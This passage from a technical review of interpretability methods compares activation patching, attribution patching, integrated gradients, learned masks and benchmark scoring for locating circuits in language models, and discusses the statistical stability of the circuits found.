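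Noise does not always exaggerate a peak, since swapping gave a sharper one than noise on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, but the name task gave them some evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the second name preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, while noise left 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only 0.49 of it after noise. One first-layer head appeared harmful under noise, although the indirect-object study had found that it helps by signalling the repetition.

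The choice of output measure also affected which heads were detected. After the swap, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect of −0.027 to count as detected, and one of the two negative name movers was missed because it scored −0.022. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the answer's probability was 0.0005 and neither negative head was detected. Both were detected using logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

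Measuring effects in probability also made the subject's last token look special, while logit difference showed only slightly larger effects there. On the factual prompts with swapped subjects, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens in probability, and 1.22 times in logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens and measuring logit difference, but which token to corrupt remains an open question. When they changed the first "Mary" and "John" instead of the second "Mary", nearly every variant found all three name movers. Changing the second "Mary" seems to locate the heads that determine which name to give, while changing the first two names seems to locate the heads that handle the names themselves. Both sets of heads belong to the circuit, so a paper that reports only one describes it incompletely.

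### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which copy very little in the intact model, had taken over. Wang and colleagues called these heads "backup name movers", and researchers now call this kind of compensation "self-repair".

Suppose a name mover head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a backup head adds 0.2, but the backup adds 1.4 when the name mover is deleted. Deleting the name mover then lowers the logit difference by 0.8, less than half of the 2.0 that the head adds in the intact model. Deleting only the backup lowers the difference by 0.2. Deleting both heads lowers it by 2.2, more than twice the sum of the two separate scores.

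Backup heads are only one source of repair. When an earlier head stops supporting the leading answer, a later head that writes against that answer has less to suppress, so its negative contribution may shrink. The final normalisation can also compensate, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

A low deletion score is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. The 0.8 figure is better for deciding whether to prune the head, since the backup will respond in the pruned model too. For explaining how the intact model reaches its answer, the better figure is 2.0, which researchers can get by holding later components at their original outputs.

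### Replacing several components together

To find components that stand in for each other, one has to replace them together, but the number of combinations grows very fast with the size of the set. GPT-2-small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and over 700 trillion sets of ten. Two shortcuts are common. Top-k selection takes the components with the highest individual scores, so it ignores interactions. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the component that contributes most given those already chosen, which takes many runs.

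Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced the search with an optimisation. Each component gets a dial m between 0 and 1:

output used = (1 − m) × own output + m × output from the altered prompt

Gradient descent then adjusts all dials at once to maximize the change in the chosen measure. One penalty keeps the number of open dials small, and another, proportional to m(1 − m), pushes each dial towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search. The search stops once the number of dials above 0.5 falls to the chosen limit.

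On a gender-bias test with GPT-2-medium, the tenth of the heads chosen by Yan and colleagues' method scored 0.203, compared with 0.208 for greedy selection and 0.191 for top-k. The method took 1.6 minutes, top-k 2.8 minutes and greedy selection almost six hours. With a tenth of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B, top-k scored 0.450 on the same test and the method 0.366, although Yan and colleagues state that their method beats top-k for every model and set size.

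Attention heads in the GPT-2 models seem to interact only modestly. Top-k usually comes within a few percent of greedy selection when the set is small, which fits the near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found. The difference is much larger for neurons, where the score of the optimised sets kept rising steeply after top-k had levelled off. Whole feed-forward blocks interact too. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring blocks at once under noise, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-block effects.

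The search needs tuning and may not find the best set of replacements. It also favours the combination that changes the measure most, which may not be a mechanism the model uses on ordinary prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the score jumped from 0.477 to 2.449 when the share of replaced heads rose from 30% to 40%. The measure is again a ratio of probabilities, so a very small denominator may explain part of this jump.

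### Swapping compared with deleting

Guo, Du and Chen (2026) argue in *Beyond Importance* that a component can matter because it carries content specific to the prompt, or because later computation breaks down without it. In their view a single score mixes the two, so they replace the same component with two different substitutes and compare the effects.

They divide GPT-2-small into 24 groups, namely the attention heads of each layer taken together and the feed-forward block of each layer. They intervene only at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. With Y for the logit difference, they define two indices:

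swap index = average of (Y − Y with a donor's output)² ÷ (2 × variance of Y)

zero index = average of (Y − Y with the output set to zero)² ÷ (2 × variance of Y)

With this divisor, an index of 1 means that the intervention changes the output as much as changing the whole prompt would, because the squared gap between the logit differences of two independently drawn prompts averages twice the variance. The formula comes from Sobol indices, which engineers use to divide a simulation's variance among its inputs. Sobol indices cannot exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat a larger value as a warning that the intervention has taken the model outside its normal range.

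Their main result for each group is the signed difference, which is the swap index minus the zero index. If it is positive, wrong content disturbs the output more than no content, and they call the group a content channel. If it is negative, they call the group a substrate, meaning that later components need it regardless of the details.

For each prompt, the method draws a donor from the ten prompts most similar to it in the size of the logit difference and in each layer's total direct logit attribution. The aim is to insert vectors that could plausibly have occurred. Each task has 500 pairs of prompt and donor. In one example, with the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor "Cologne Carnival can be found in", swapping the output of the first feed-forward block moved "Yahoo" from first place in the predictions to 95th.

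On factual recall, this block ranks 11th of 24 by direct logit attribution, 9th by zero ablation and 13th by a gradient-based estimate of patching, but 1st by the swap index. Its swap index is 0.181, which is 2.31 times its zero index.

The change in rank is less clear evidence for swapping than it seems. In their pruning test, Guo and colleagues rank groups under zero ablation by the average drop in the logit difference, in which rises and falls cancel. If the 9th place comes from the same kind of average, part of the gap is due to squaring. When they used squared changes for deletion too, the block came first under both zero and mean ablation. Squaring also gives the most weight to the prompts with the largest changes, which were concentrated in certain relations. The swap index was 0.93 for statements about ownership, like the Yahoo example, but 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations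 they examined separately. In the gradient-based estimate, changes on different prompts do not cancel, and the block still ranked between 9th and 14th under three ways of averaging, but none of the three squares the changes.

Their extra tests make it possible to compare substitutes at two places in the same model. The zero and mean figures come from a rerun in which the matched donors gave 0.170 and 0.038. The zero figures are calculated by subtraction.

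| Substitute | First feed-forward block | Attention in the tenth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Matched donor | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random donor, same task | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Donor from the name task | 0.196 | 0.083 |

Guo and colleagues describe the mean as a gentler deletion than zero, but here it changed the output more.

Some of the advantage of donors over deletion is arithmetic. Suppose a component adds −1 or +1 to the logit difference, equally often, in a model where everything afterwards is a plain sum. Replacing its value with zero or with its mean gives an average squared change of 1. Swapping in the value from a random donor changes nothing half the time and shifts the logit difference by 2 otherwise, so the average squared change is 2. If the component adds 1 or 3 instead, the swap still gives 2 and the mean still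 gives 1, but zero gives 5. The swap score minus the zero score is therefore positive for the first component and negative for the second, although both carry the same information. In such a model, this difference is positive when the standard deviation of a component's contribution across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean, and negative when it is smaller. The swap score is always twice the score from mean replacement, so the positive difference between the two, which Guo and colleagues offer as a check, is expected for any component whose contribution varies.

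Their controlled donors are more informative about content. On a separate set of prompts, the first block's swap index was 0.214 when the donor differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when it shared the subject, and 0.081 when it shared the relation. For attention in the tenth layer, sharing the subject was what lowered the index, from 0.067 to 0.014. They conclude that the early block carries the relation and the later heads retrieve something about the subject.

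The first block may carry something simpler, because at the last position it receives little more than the last word of the prompt and what one layer of attention has added. Prompts with the same relation often end in the same words, so the swap may mainly exchange "by" for "in". This would also explain why the block's difference is negative on the name task (−0.122). Prompts in that task typically end in "to", so a donor would supply nearly the same vector, while setting the output to zero would remove it. Zhang and Nanda also note that this block strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

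In a test on factual recall, Guo and colleagues kept two groups and zeroed the other 22 at the last position. Keeping the two groups with the highest swap index gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the top two by zero ablation and 91.2% for the intact model. With four groups kept, the zero-ablation ranking did slightly better (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two rankings did equally well.

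Guo and colleagues limit their claims to the last position and to single-token answers. Studies that trace facts usually intervene at the subject's tokens, so a different ranking there would not contradict theirs. They also acknowledge that their matching does not balance the donors on everything that could matter. Matched pairs shared a relation more often than balanced pairs would. After they reweighted to correct for this, the first block still ranked highest, at 0.197. Its index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 as they widened the pool from the single nearest donor to the whole task. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice among factual donors. The label "content channel" depends on further assumptions about how a component's output divides into content and substrate, and if those assumptions fail, the size of the error cannot be observed in a real model.

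## Estimating component effects at scale

Activation patching takes one run per component per prompt pair. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and a feed-forward block, which makes 1,056 components. Scoring all of them on 1,000 prompt pairs takes about 1.06 million patched runs, or 29 hours at an assumed speed of ten runs per second. Llama-2-7B-chat has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so scoring every neuron on the same 1,000 pairs would take 352 million runs, or more than a year at the same speed.

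Attribution patching estimates the same effects from about 2,000 forward passes, which are the clean and corrupted runs of each pair, and 1,000 backward passes. A backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the slope of the output measure with respect to every number inside the model at once. It requires roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole job takes under seven minutes at the same speed. Scoring neurons instead of heads adds very little time.

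### The first-order estimate

Write h for a component's output vector and m(h) for the output measure, with everything after the component recomputed. Let g be the gradient, the list of slopes of m with respect to each entry of h on the clean run. If the researcher patches the corrupted output into the clean run, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

m(h_corrupted) ≈ m(h_clean) + (h_corrupted − h_clean) · g

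and therefore

effect = m(h_clean) − m(h_corrupted) ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · g

Suppose a head writes (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, and g is (0.5, −0.2). The estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. It uses only values from the two ordinary runs and the backward pass. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes effects that pass through later components, because the gradient includes them. Like the slope estimate in the one-number model, it is exact if the response is a straight line.

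Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that researchers explaining image classifiers and similar networks knew this formula as input times gradient before people working on language models rediscovered it. To estimate the opposite intervention, patching a clean output into the corrupted run, one takes the gradient from the corrupted run instead, and the two estimates can differ a great deal.

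### Saturation, and gradients along a path

The estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a component writes a single number h, and the output measure equals h up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The component writes 8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching changes the measure by 1. The slope on the clean run is 0, which gives an estimate of 8 × 0 = 0 and misses the effect altogether. Using the corrupted run's slope of 1 instead gives 8 × 1 = 8, eight times the true effect.

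Attention levels off in the same way. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first has an attention score 5 higher than the second. The softmax then puts a weight of 0.993 on the first. If a patch to the query reverses the gap to −5, the weight falls to 0.007, a drop of 0.99. The first-order estimate of the drop is only 0.07, because the slope on the original run is 0.0066 per unit and the gap changes by 10 units.

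The new attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so a direct remedy in this case is to compute them exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. GIM, a recent gradient method, takes a rougher approach and computes the slope as if the scores were half as far apart. This gives a fall of 0.35 here, which is better but still far off. AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching, addresses such failures but requires more compute. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, it took between 1,000 and 32,000 backward passes per task, while plain attribution patching took at most 1,000.

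Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. It averages the slope over a path from the corrupted state to the clean one:

score = (h_clean − h_corrupted) · (average of g along the path)

In the first example the slope is 1 over the first eighth of the path and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 1/8 and the score is 8 × 1/8 = 1, which is correct. In practice one computes the slope at a few evenly spaced points, and too few can miss the part of the path where the slope isn't 0. Five points (1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8) all fall where the slope is 0, so the score is 0. With ten points, only the first, at 0.8, falls where the slope is 1, so the score is 8 × 1/10 = 0.8. Expected gradients, a variant that needs less computation, picks one random point on the path for each prompt pair and averages over many pairs.

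The path usually runs between the two inputs, and a component deep inside the model may not change evenly along it. Suppose the input moves from 0 to 1, the component writes the square of the input, and the output measure is the square of what the component writes. The true effect is 1. The common formula multiplies the component's total change by the average slope of the output measure with respect to the component, which gives 0.67. Conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the component's change during that step and sums the results, which gives 1. Arora and colleagues call the common formula mathematically incorrect, though they found that the two methods usually agree closely in practice.

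EAP-IG applies the common formula to connections between components. The earlier component's output is one term in the sum that forms the later component's input. EAP-IG multiplies the change in that term by the average gradient at the later component's input to estimate the effect of patching only that connection. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 540,000 pairs in which one component can feed another, so running exact path patching on all of them is impractical for most purposes.

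### Relevance propagation

AttnLRP and RelP keep the backward pass but change the slopes it uses. Both derive from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and passes credit back through the layers. Its guiding principle, conservation, is that the credit in every layer should sum to the same total.

Ordinary gradients do not conserve credit. In the earlier example of a neuron that multiplies a gate of 3 by a content value of 2, the slope is 2 with respect to the gate and 3 with respect to the content. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 6 for each, or 12 in total, but the neuron's output is only 6. Halving both slopes brings the total back to 6. The other rules mostly treat part of a formula as a constant, fixed at its value from the actual run.

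| Operation | RelP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the scale fixed | Same |
| Neuron's non-linear function, written as input × factor | Hold the factor fixed | Same |
| Gate × content | Halve both slopes | Same |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed, so queries and keys get no credit | Halve the slopes in query × key and in weight × value; leave the softmax as it is |

The rules conserve credit for an output, while patching measures a change in output. In the comparisons below, both methods multiply the altered gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose the gate is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the content is 2 on both. The product falls from 6 to 2, a change of 4. The gradient with respect to the gate equals the content, 2, and the rules halve it to 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. The ordinary gradient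 gives the correct change, 2 × 2 = 4.

Conservation does not seem to explain why these methods work. Arora and colleagues tried a version of RelP that breaks conservation by letting the ordinary gradient pass through queries and keys. It scored 0.85 on the benchmark described below, somewhat better than RelP's 0.72. They also tried a new softmax rule that conserves credit, which scored 0.56. AttnLRP scored 1.32, and its advantage over RelP more likely comes from giving queries and keys some credit in a workable way.

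### Changing many components at once

The Shapley value comes from game theory, and averages a component's effect over every possible state of the other components. Let v(S) be the output measure when the components in a set S keep their normal outputs and the researcher replaces all the rest. For n components,

Shapley value of c = Σ over sets S without c of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with c) − v(S) ]

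The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before c. So one can picture restoring the components in a random order, recording what c adds when it is restored, and averaging over orders.

In the one-number model that starts at 0, the head adds 2 if it comes before the block and 3 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 2.5. The block adds 1 if it comes after the head and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.5. The two values sum to the whole output of 3, whereas the deletion scores summed to 4. The name mover and its backup from the previous section get 1.4 and 0.8. The backup adds only 0.2 in the intact model, but its value is high because in half of the orders it is added first and produces most of the name mover's effect. Whether 0.8 is a fair description of the backup depends on the purpose of the score.

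Computing exact Shapley values for 1,056 components means running the model on 2^1056 sets, a number with 318 digits. Researchers instead sample random orders of the components. Each order takes 1,057 runs and gives one observation of every component's contribution, so sampling one order for each of 1,000 prompt pairs takes about as many runs as patching every component once on each pair. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If a component's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05, and 400 orders are needed to halve it. Zhang and colleagues list a 2020 method called Neuron Shapley as the main example for components.

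Regression offers another way to use runs in which many components change together. The researcher ablates a random set of components, records the output, repeats this many times, and fits

output ≈ b + w_1 z_1 + … + w_n z_n

where z_c is 1 if component c kept its output and 0 if not. The coefficient w_c is the component's score. COAR, the method in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, works this way. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a technique called datamodels, which fits the same kind of equation to find out which training examples matter. Datamodels are very expensive because every random subset requires training a new model, whereas ablating components takes only another run.

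The coefficients estimate different quantities depending on how many components the researcher ablates at a time. For the name mover, removal causes a drop of 0.8 if the backup is present and 2.0 if it is absent. If each run ablates a random tenth of the components, the backup is present in 90% of runs and the coefficient is 0.92. If each run ablates half, the coefficient is 1.4, the same as the Shapley value.

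### Learned masks

Yan and colleagues' search in the previous section, which gives each component an adjustable dial, is an example of a learned mask. It looks for the replacements that change the output most. Most mask methods instead look for the components that a behaviour needs, so they reward a mask for preserving the output and penalise it for each component it keeps. In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), Nam and colleagues fit gates of this kind to attention heads.

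The penalty is awkward. A researcher has to tune its strength, training can be unstable, and a circuit of a different size requires a new mask. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, drops the penalty and learns one ranking for all sizes. Each component c has a score s_c, which starts at 0. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a prompt pair and a random budget k between 1 and n − 1.
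2. Give each component a weight α_c = σ(s_c + t), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Choose t so that the weights sum to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output set to α_c × own output + (1 − α_c) × output on the corrupted prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to raise the logit difference in favour of the clean answer.

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so smaller circuits sit inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the name.

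The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so each run places every component at the same point between its corrupted and clean states. Arora and colleagues prove that the first update, averaged over budgets and with plain gradient descent, equals an integrated-gradients score that weights the middle of the path most, minus the average of that score over components. Later updates differ from integrated gradients because the model runs with the low-scoring components already mostly replaced. A component's score can therefore rise or fall depending on which others are kept, and no single-component estimate accounts for this.

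### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025, and one of its tracks ranks methods that locate circuits. It uses four models, from GPT-2-small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the Mary and John prompts, addition and subtraction, and three sets of multiple-choice questions, which together make 12 pairs of model and task. A method submits a score for each component, or for each connection. The benchmark keeps the top k, replaces all the others with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, and records the logit difference d(k). Then

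faithfulness(k) = [ d(k) − d(0) ] ÷ [ d(n) − d(0) ]

where d(0) is the result with everything replaced and d(n) the result of the intact model. The main measure, the circuit performance ratio or CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve for circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the components. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.25.

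Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka attribution leads the official leaderboard for connections, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. For whole components, they tuned and reran many of the other methods. The table gives averages over the 12 pairs on the validation data. Higher is also better for compactness, a second measure explained below.

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
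|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (input × gradient) | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Activation patching, corrupted into clean | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
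| Learned mask (DBM) | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Learned mask (Node Pruning) | 3,000 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The passes are backward passes, except for activation patching, which needs only forward passes. Increasing the number of steps from five to ten improves integrated gradients a lot, but increasing it to thirty brings no further improvement, much as in the levelling-off example. Expected gradients does as well as integrated gradients with ten or thirty steps, using at most a tenth as many passes. Matryoshka attribution scores 1.33 without its learning stage, about the same as expected gradients, so its lead comes from the learning.

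AtP* and plain AtP differ by at most 0.03 on the eight pairs for which both have scores. AtP is another name for attribution patching, yet it scores 0.77 on the name task in GPT-2-small while the table's first method scores 0.25. A difference in implementation, such as ranking components by the absolute size of their effects, could explain this. A benchmark result for "attribution patching" may therefore not apply to another implementation.

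On the test data, Matryoshka attribution had a higher CPR than nearly every other method on all 12 pairs. The gap was much smaller, averaging 0.21, when the two older mask methods could train a separate mask for each circuit size. Training those masks took about fifty times as much compute.

### What the benchmark rewards

Activation patching scores below several of its own approximations, even though it computes single-component effects exactly. This can happen because the benchmark replaces most of the model at once, so it measures the joint effect of many replacements. Patching clean outputs into corrupted runs one component at a time averages only 0.28, barely better than a random ranking, probably because restoring one component can seldom do much while all the components it works with remain corrupted.

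Arora and colleagues also describe two flaws in CPR. The first is that faithfulness has no upper limit. When they scored connections, Matryoshka attribution reached a CPR of 10.59 on the name task in GPT-2-small. This means that, averaged over circuit sizes, removing connections raised the logit difference to roughly ten times its normal distance from the corrupted result. As with the totals above 100 in Jantsch and colleagues' test, a value this far above 1 does not mean greater fidelity.

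The second flaw is that large circuits dominate the area. Circuits with at most a tenth of the components account for less than a tenth of it. Suppose a ranking's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.2 at every size up to a fifth of the model, 3 at half the model and 1 at the full model. The ranking's CPR is about 1.5, higher than that of a perfect copy, although none of its small circuits work.

Compactness addresses both problems. It measures how often the clean answer's logit exceeds the corrupted answer's, and it gives small circuits much more weight by averaging over sizes on a logarithmic scale. Matryoshka attribution and ten-step integrated gradients score almost the same for components (0.48 and 0.47). For connections, EAP-IG scores about 0.93 and Matryoshka attribution 0.83. Drawing small budgets more often during training closes nearly all of that gap for Matryoshka attribution and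 lowers its CPR only slightly.

The choice of output measure matters as much as the area. Arora and colleagues retrained Matryoshka attribution with different objectives on ten tasks. Its CPR was 1.67 when it was trained to maximise the logit difference, and 0.98 when it was trained to match the full model's whole output distribution. Its compactness was the same in both cases. The second result is more faithful in the usual sense, but it would rank far lower on the leaderboard.

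The results also depend on what replaces a component's output. Under zero ablation, the gradient methods that do well with corrupted outputs lose much of their performance, and AttnLRP clearly beats expected gradients, although the two score about the same in the table. Reversing the intervention also changes the results. A version trained to find components whose replacement produces the corrupted answer does better when the test measures that, but worse on the standard test.

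Matryoshka attribution trains on the same kind of replacement and the same output measure that the benchmark uses to score it. Arora and colleagues see this as a strength, since a researcher can state the goal and optimise for it directly. The test prompts are separate from the training prompts, so a high score is good evidence that the ranking finds circuits that produce a large logit difference under this kind of replacement. It is weaker evidence about which components carry out the computation.

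The Matryoshka attribution paper's own results on arithmetic show that a method can get a high CPR without finding the neurons known to compute the answers. An earlier study had used interventions to identify such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for addition and similar problems. With the default setting of Adam, a common training algorithm, Matryoshka attribution found these neurons no more often than chance, yet its CPR on addition was above 3.5 in every version tested with that setting, against 0.99 for integrated gradients. The default makes Adam respond mainly to the sign of each gradient, so a neuron with a tiny effect can gain score as fast as an important one. With a setting that preserves the size of the gradients, the method found the known neurons at least as well as integrated gradients did.

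Some evidence from outside the benchmark's measures supports the method. When the method learned separate rankings for subtraction, addition and a task about months, the same two attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B came near the top of all three. Earlier work had tied those heads to arithmetic.

### Checking the estimate against full patching

Attribution patching was originally meant to predict the results of activation patching, so it can also be judged by how well it does that. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 attention heads. The model had to complete abstract patterns, for example by supplying the last word in a sequence of the form AAABAAAB. The researchers patched each head's average clean output into corrupted prompts at the last position, measured the gain in the correct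 answer's probability, and computed attribution patching's first-order estimate on the same trials.

The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.983. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150, but the rank correlation over the whole list was 0.60. Jantsch and colleagues saw a similar gap with their method and attributed it to the many heads with almost no effect. Pinier and colleagues conclude that the estimate is good enough to select strong heads, but that the full rankings are not interchangeable. They also caution that checking the estimate on one model does not establish its accuracy on the 16 others, where they used the estimate alone.

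This is much better than attribution patching's 0.46 on the benchmark, probably because the two studies scored different sets of components. Pinier and colleagues scored only attention heads. Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods agree with Matryoshka attribution about heads but are inaccurate on feed-forward blocks. The results also depend on the task. On one subject–verb agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, a single gradient had a CPR of 1.21, close to the 1.25 of integrated gradients. On addition, the single gradient had a CPR of 0.14, worse than a random ranking, while integrated gradients had 1.20.

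For attention heads, then, a sensible procedure is to rank them by attribution patching and patch the top-ranked ones exactly. With 1,000 prompt pairs and a shortlist of 150 heads, this takes about 150,000 patched runs instead of 5.12 million. The exact runs will reveal any head that attribution patching overrated, but not one that it left off the shortlist. At the overlap that Pinier and colleagues found, the shortlist would miss 13 or 14 of the true top 150. A shortlist of feed-forward blocks is less reliable, but a model has far fewer blocks than heads, so patching them all exactly is usually feasible.

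## From single prompts to a general claim

An exact patching score describes one pair of prompts, but a claim such as "this head copies the recipient's name" covers sentences that nobody has run through the model. The evidence for such a claim is usually an average over a set of similar prompts.

### The average and its error

To support such a claim, a researcher first chooses a population of prompts, for example every sentence that a Mary and John template can produce from a list of names and places. She then draws n prompts from it, scores the component on each, and takes the mean. If the draws are independent, the uncertainty of that mean is

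standard error = standard deviation of the scores across prompts ÷ √n

In about 95% of samples, the sample mean lies within two standard errors of the true mean, which here is the mean over all prompts from the template. A thousand more prompts from the same template would shrink the standard error, but they wouldn't show whether the head does the same thing in newspaper articles.

Suppose head A has a mean score of 0.30 and head B has 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their scores are uncorrelated across prompts. With 100 prompts, each mean has a standard error of 0.05. The gap between them has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 100) = 0.071, because both means vary. The gap of 0.05 is therefore only 0.7 standard errors, too small to tell which head has the higher true mean. If 0.30 and 0.25 are the true means, about one sample in four would put B ahead. Making the gap equal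 to two standard errors would take 800 prompts, since 2 × 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 800) = 0.05. Even then, half of all samples would show a gap of less than two standard errors, because sample gaps scatter around the true one.

Real scores may well be correlated. If A and B matter on the same prompts, subtracting B's score from A's on each prompt cancels much of the variation. With a correlation of 0.8, 160 prompts would be enough, but it would take 1,200 with a correlation of −0.5, which could arise if the heads do the same job on different prompts. It is therefore best to score both heads on the same prompts and compute the standard error of the differences.

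Using the mean to summarize a component's scores across prompts is also a choice. A head that adds 4 to the logit difference on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest has a mean score of 0.4 and a median of 0, so two researchers can report different scores without disagreeing about what the head does.

### Many components and one cut-off

Most studies score every component and keep those above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.275, halfway between the mean scores of A and B. In samples of 100 prompts, A would pass 69% of the time and B 31%. Two researchers with separate samples would agree on whether A belongs in the circuit only 57% of the time, although their estimates of its mean would typically differ by less than 0.1. A circuit's stability therefore depends heavily on how many components score close to the cut-off.

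Testing many components also produces false positives. If none of GPT-2-small's 144 heads had any effect and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, about seven would appear significant. With the 32,491 connections between components that Méloux and colleagues count in the same model, about 1,600 would. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. A head's score must then be at least 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2, and a connection's at least 4.8. A looser alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components that pass. This may suit a researcher drawing up a shortlist for exact patching, where a few wrong entries do little harm.

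Selection also inflates the scores of the components that pass. If all 144 heads had a true mean of 0, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.05, the largest sample mean would still average about 0.13. Rescoring the selected heads on new prompts removes this bias.

A statistically significant difference from zero is a fairly weak finding. Nearly every component of a trained network probably has some effect, so with enough prompts nearly every component will pass this test. A better test is whether the effect is large enough to matter for the purpose. Zhang and Nanda's rule for heads, two standard deviations from the average effect, compares heads with each other and doesn't measure how much a head's own score would change on other prompts.

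A method that ranks components well may still give unreliable error bars. *High-Dimensional Statistics* concludes from problems with many variables and few observations that good estimates do not guarantee valid statements of uncertainty.

### How much scores and circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation on three tasks: the Mary and John prompts, subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. They used GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the base model and one trained to follow instructions.

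They began with single connections in GPT-2-small, on the name and year tasks. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was about half the mean. When they estimated the same effects by attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They concluded that identifying stable circuits from a finite sample of such scores is precarious.

The first ratio, a standard deviation of half the mean, gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean over 100 prompts. Heads A and B would then have standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.125, and 61 prompts, instead of 800, would separate them by two standard errors. With standard deviations equal to the means, it would take 244 prompts. The gradient estimate therefore needs about four times as many prompts in this example, which is acceptable for a method that is so much faster. However, the estimated effects were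 generally smaller than the exact ones, and averaging over more prompts makes the estimates more precise without removing this bias.

Méloux and colleagues then examined whole circuits. A researcher with one dataset cannot see directly how the result would change with another, so they used the bootstrap, which makes new datasets out of the old one. From 500 prompts, for example, one draws 500 with replacement. Some prompts then occur more than once, and about 37% do not occur at all. Méloux and colleagues made 100 such datasets for each combination of task and model, and reran the whole search on each, using EAP-IG to score the connections. In separate experiments they drew fresh datasets from the same source or paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

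overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in at least one of them

Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an overlap of 14 ÷ 26 = 0.54. Méloux and colleagues also report each circuit's error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| Task and model | Error, resampled data | Overlap, resampled data | Overlap, fresh datasets | Overlap, paraphrases |
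|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2-small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
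| Agreement, GPT-2-small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
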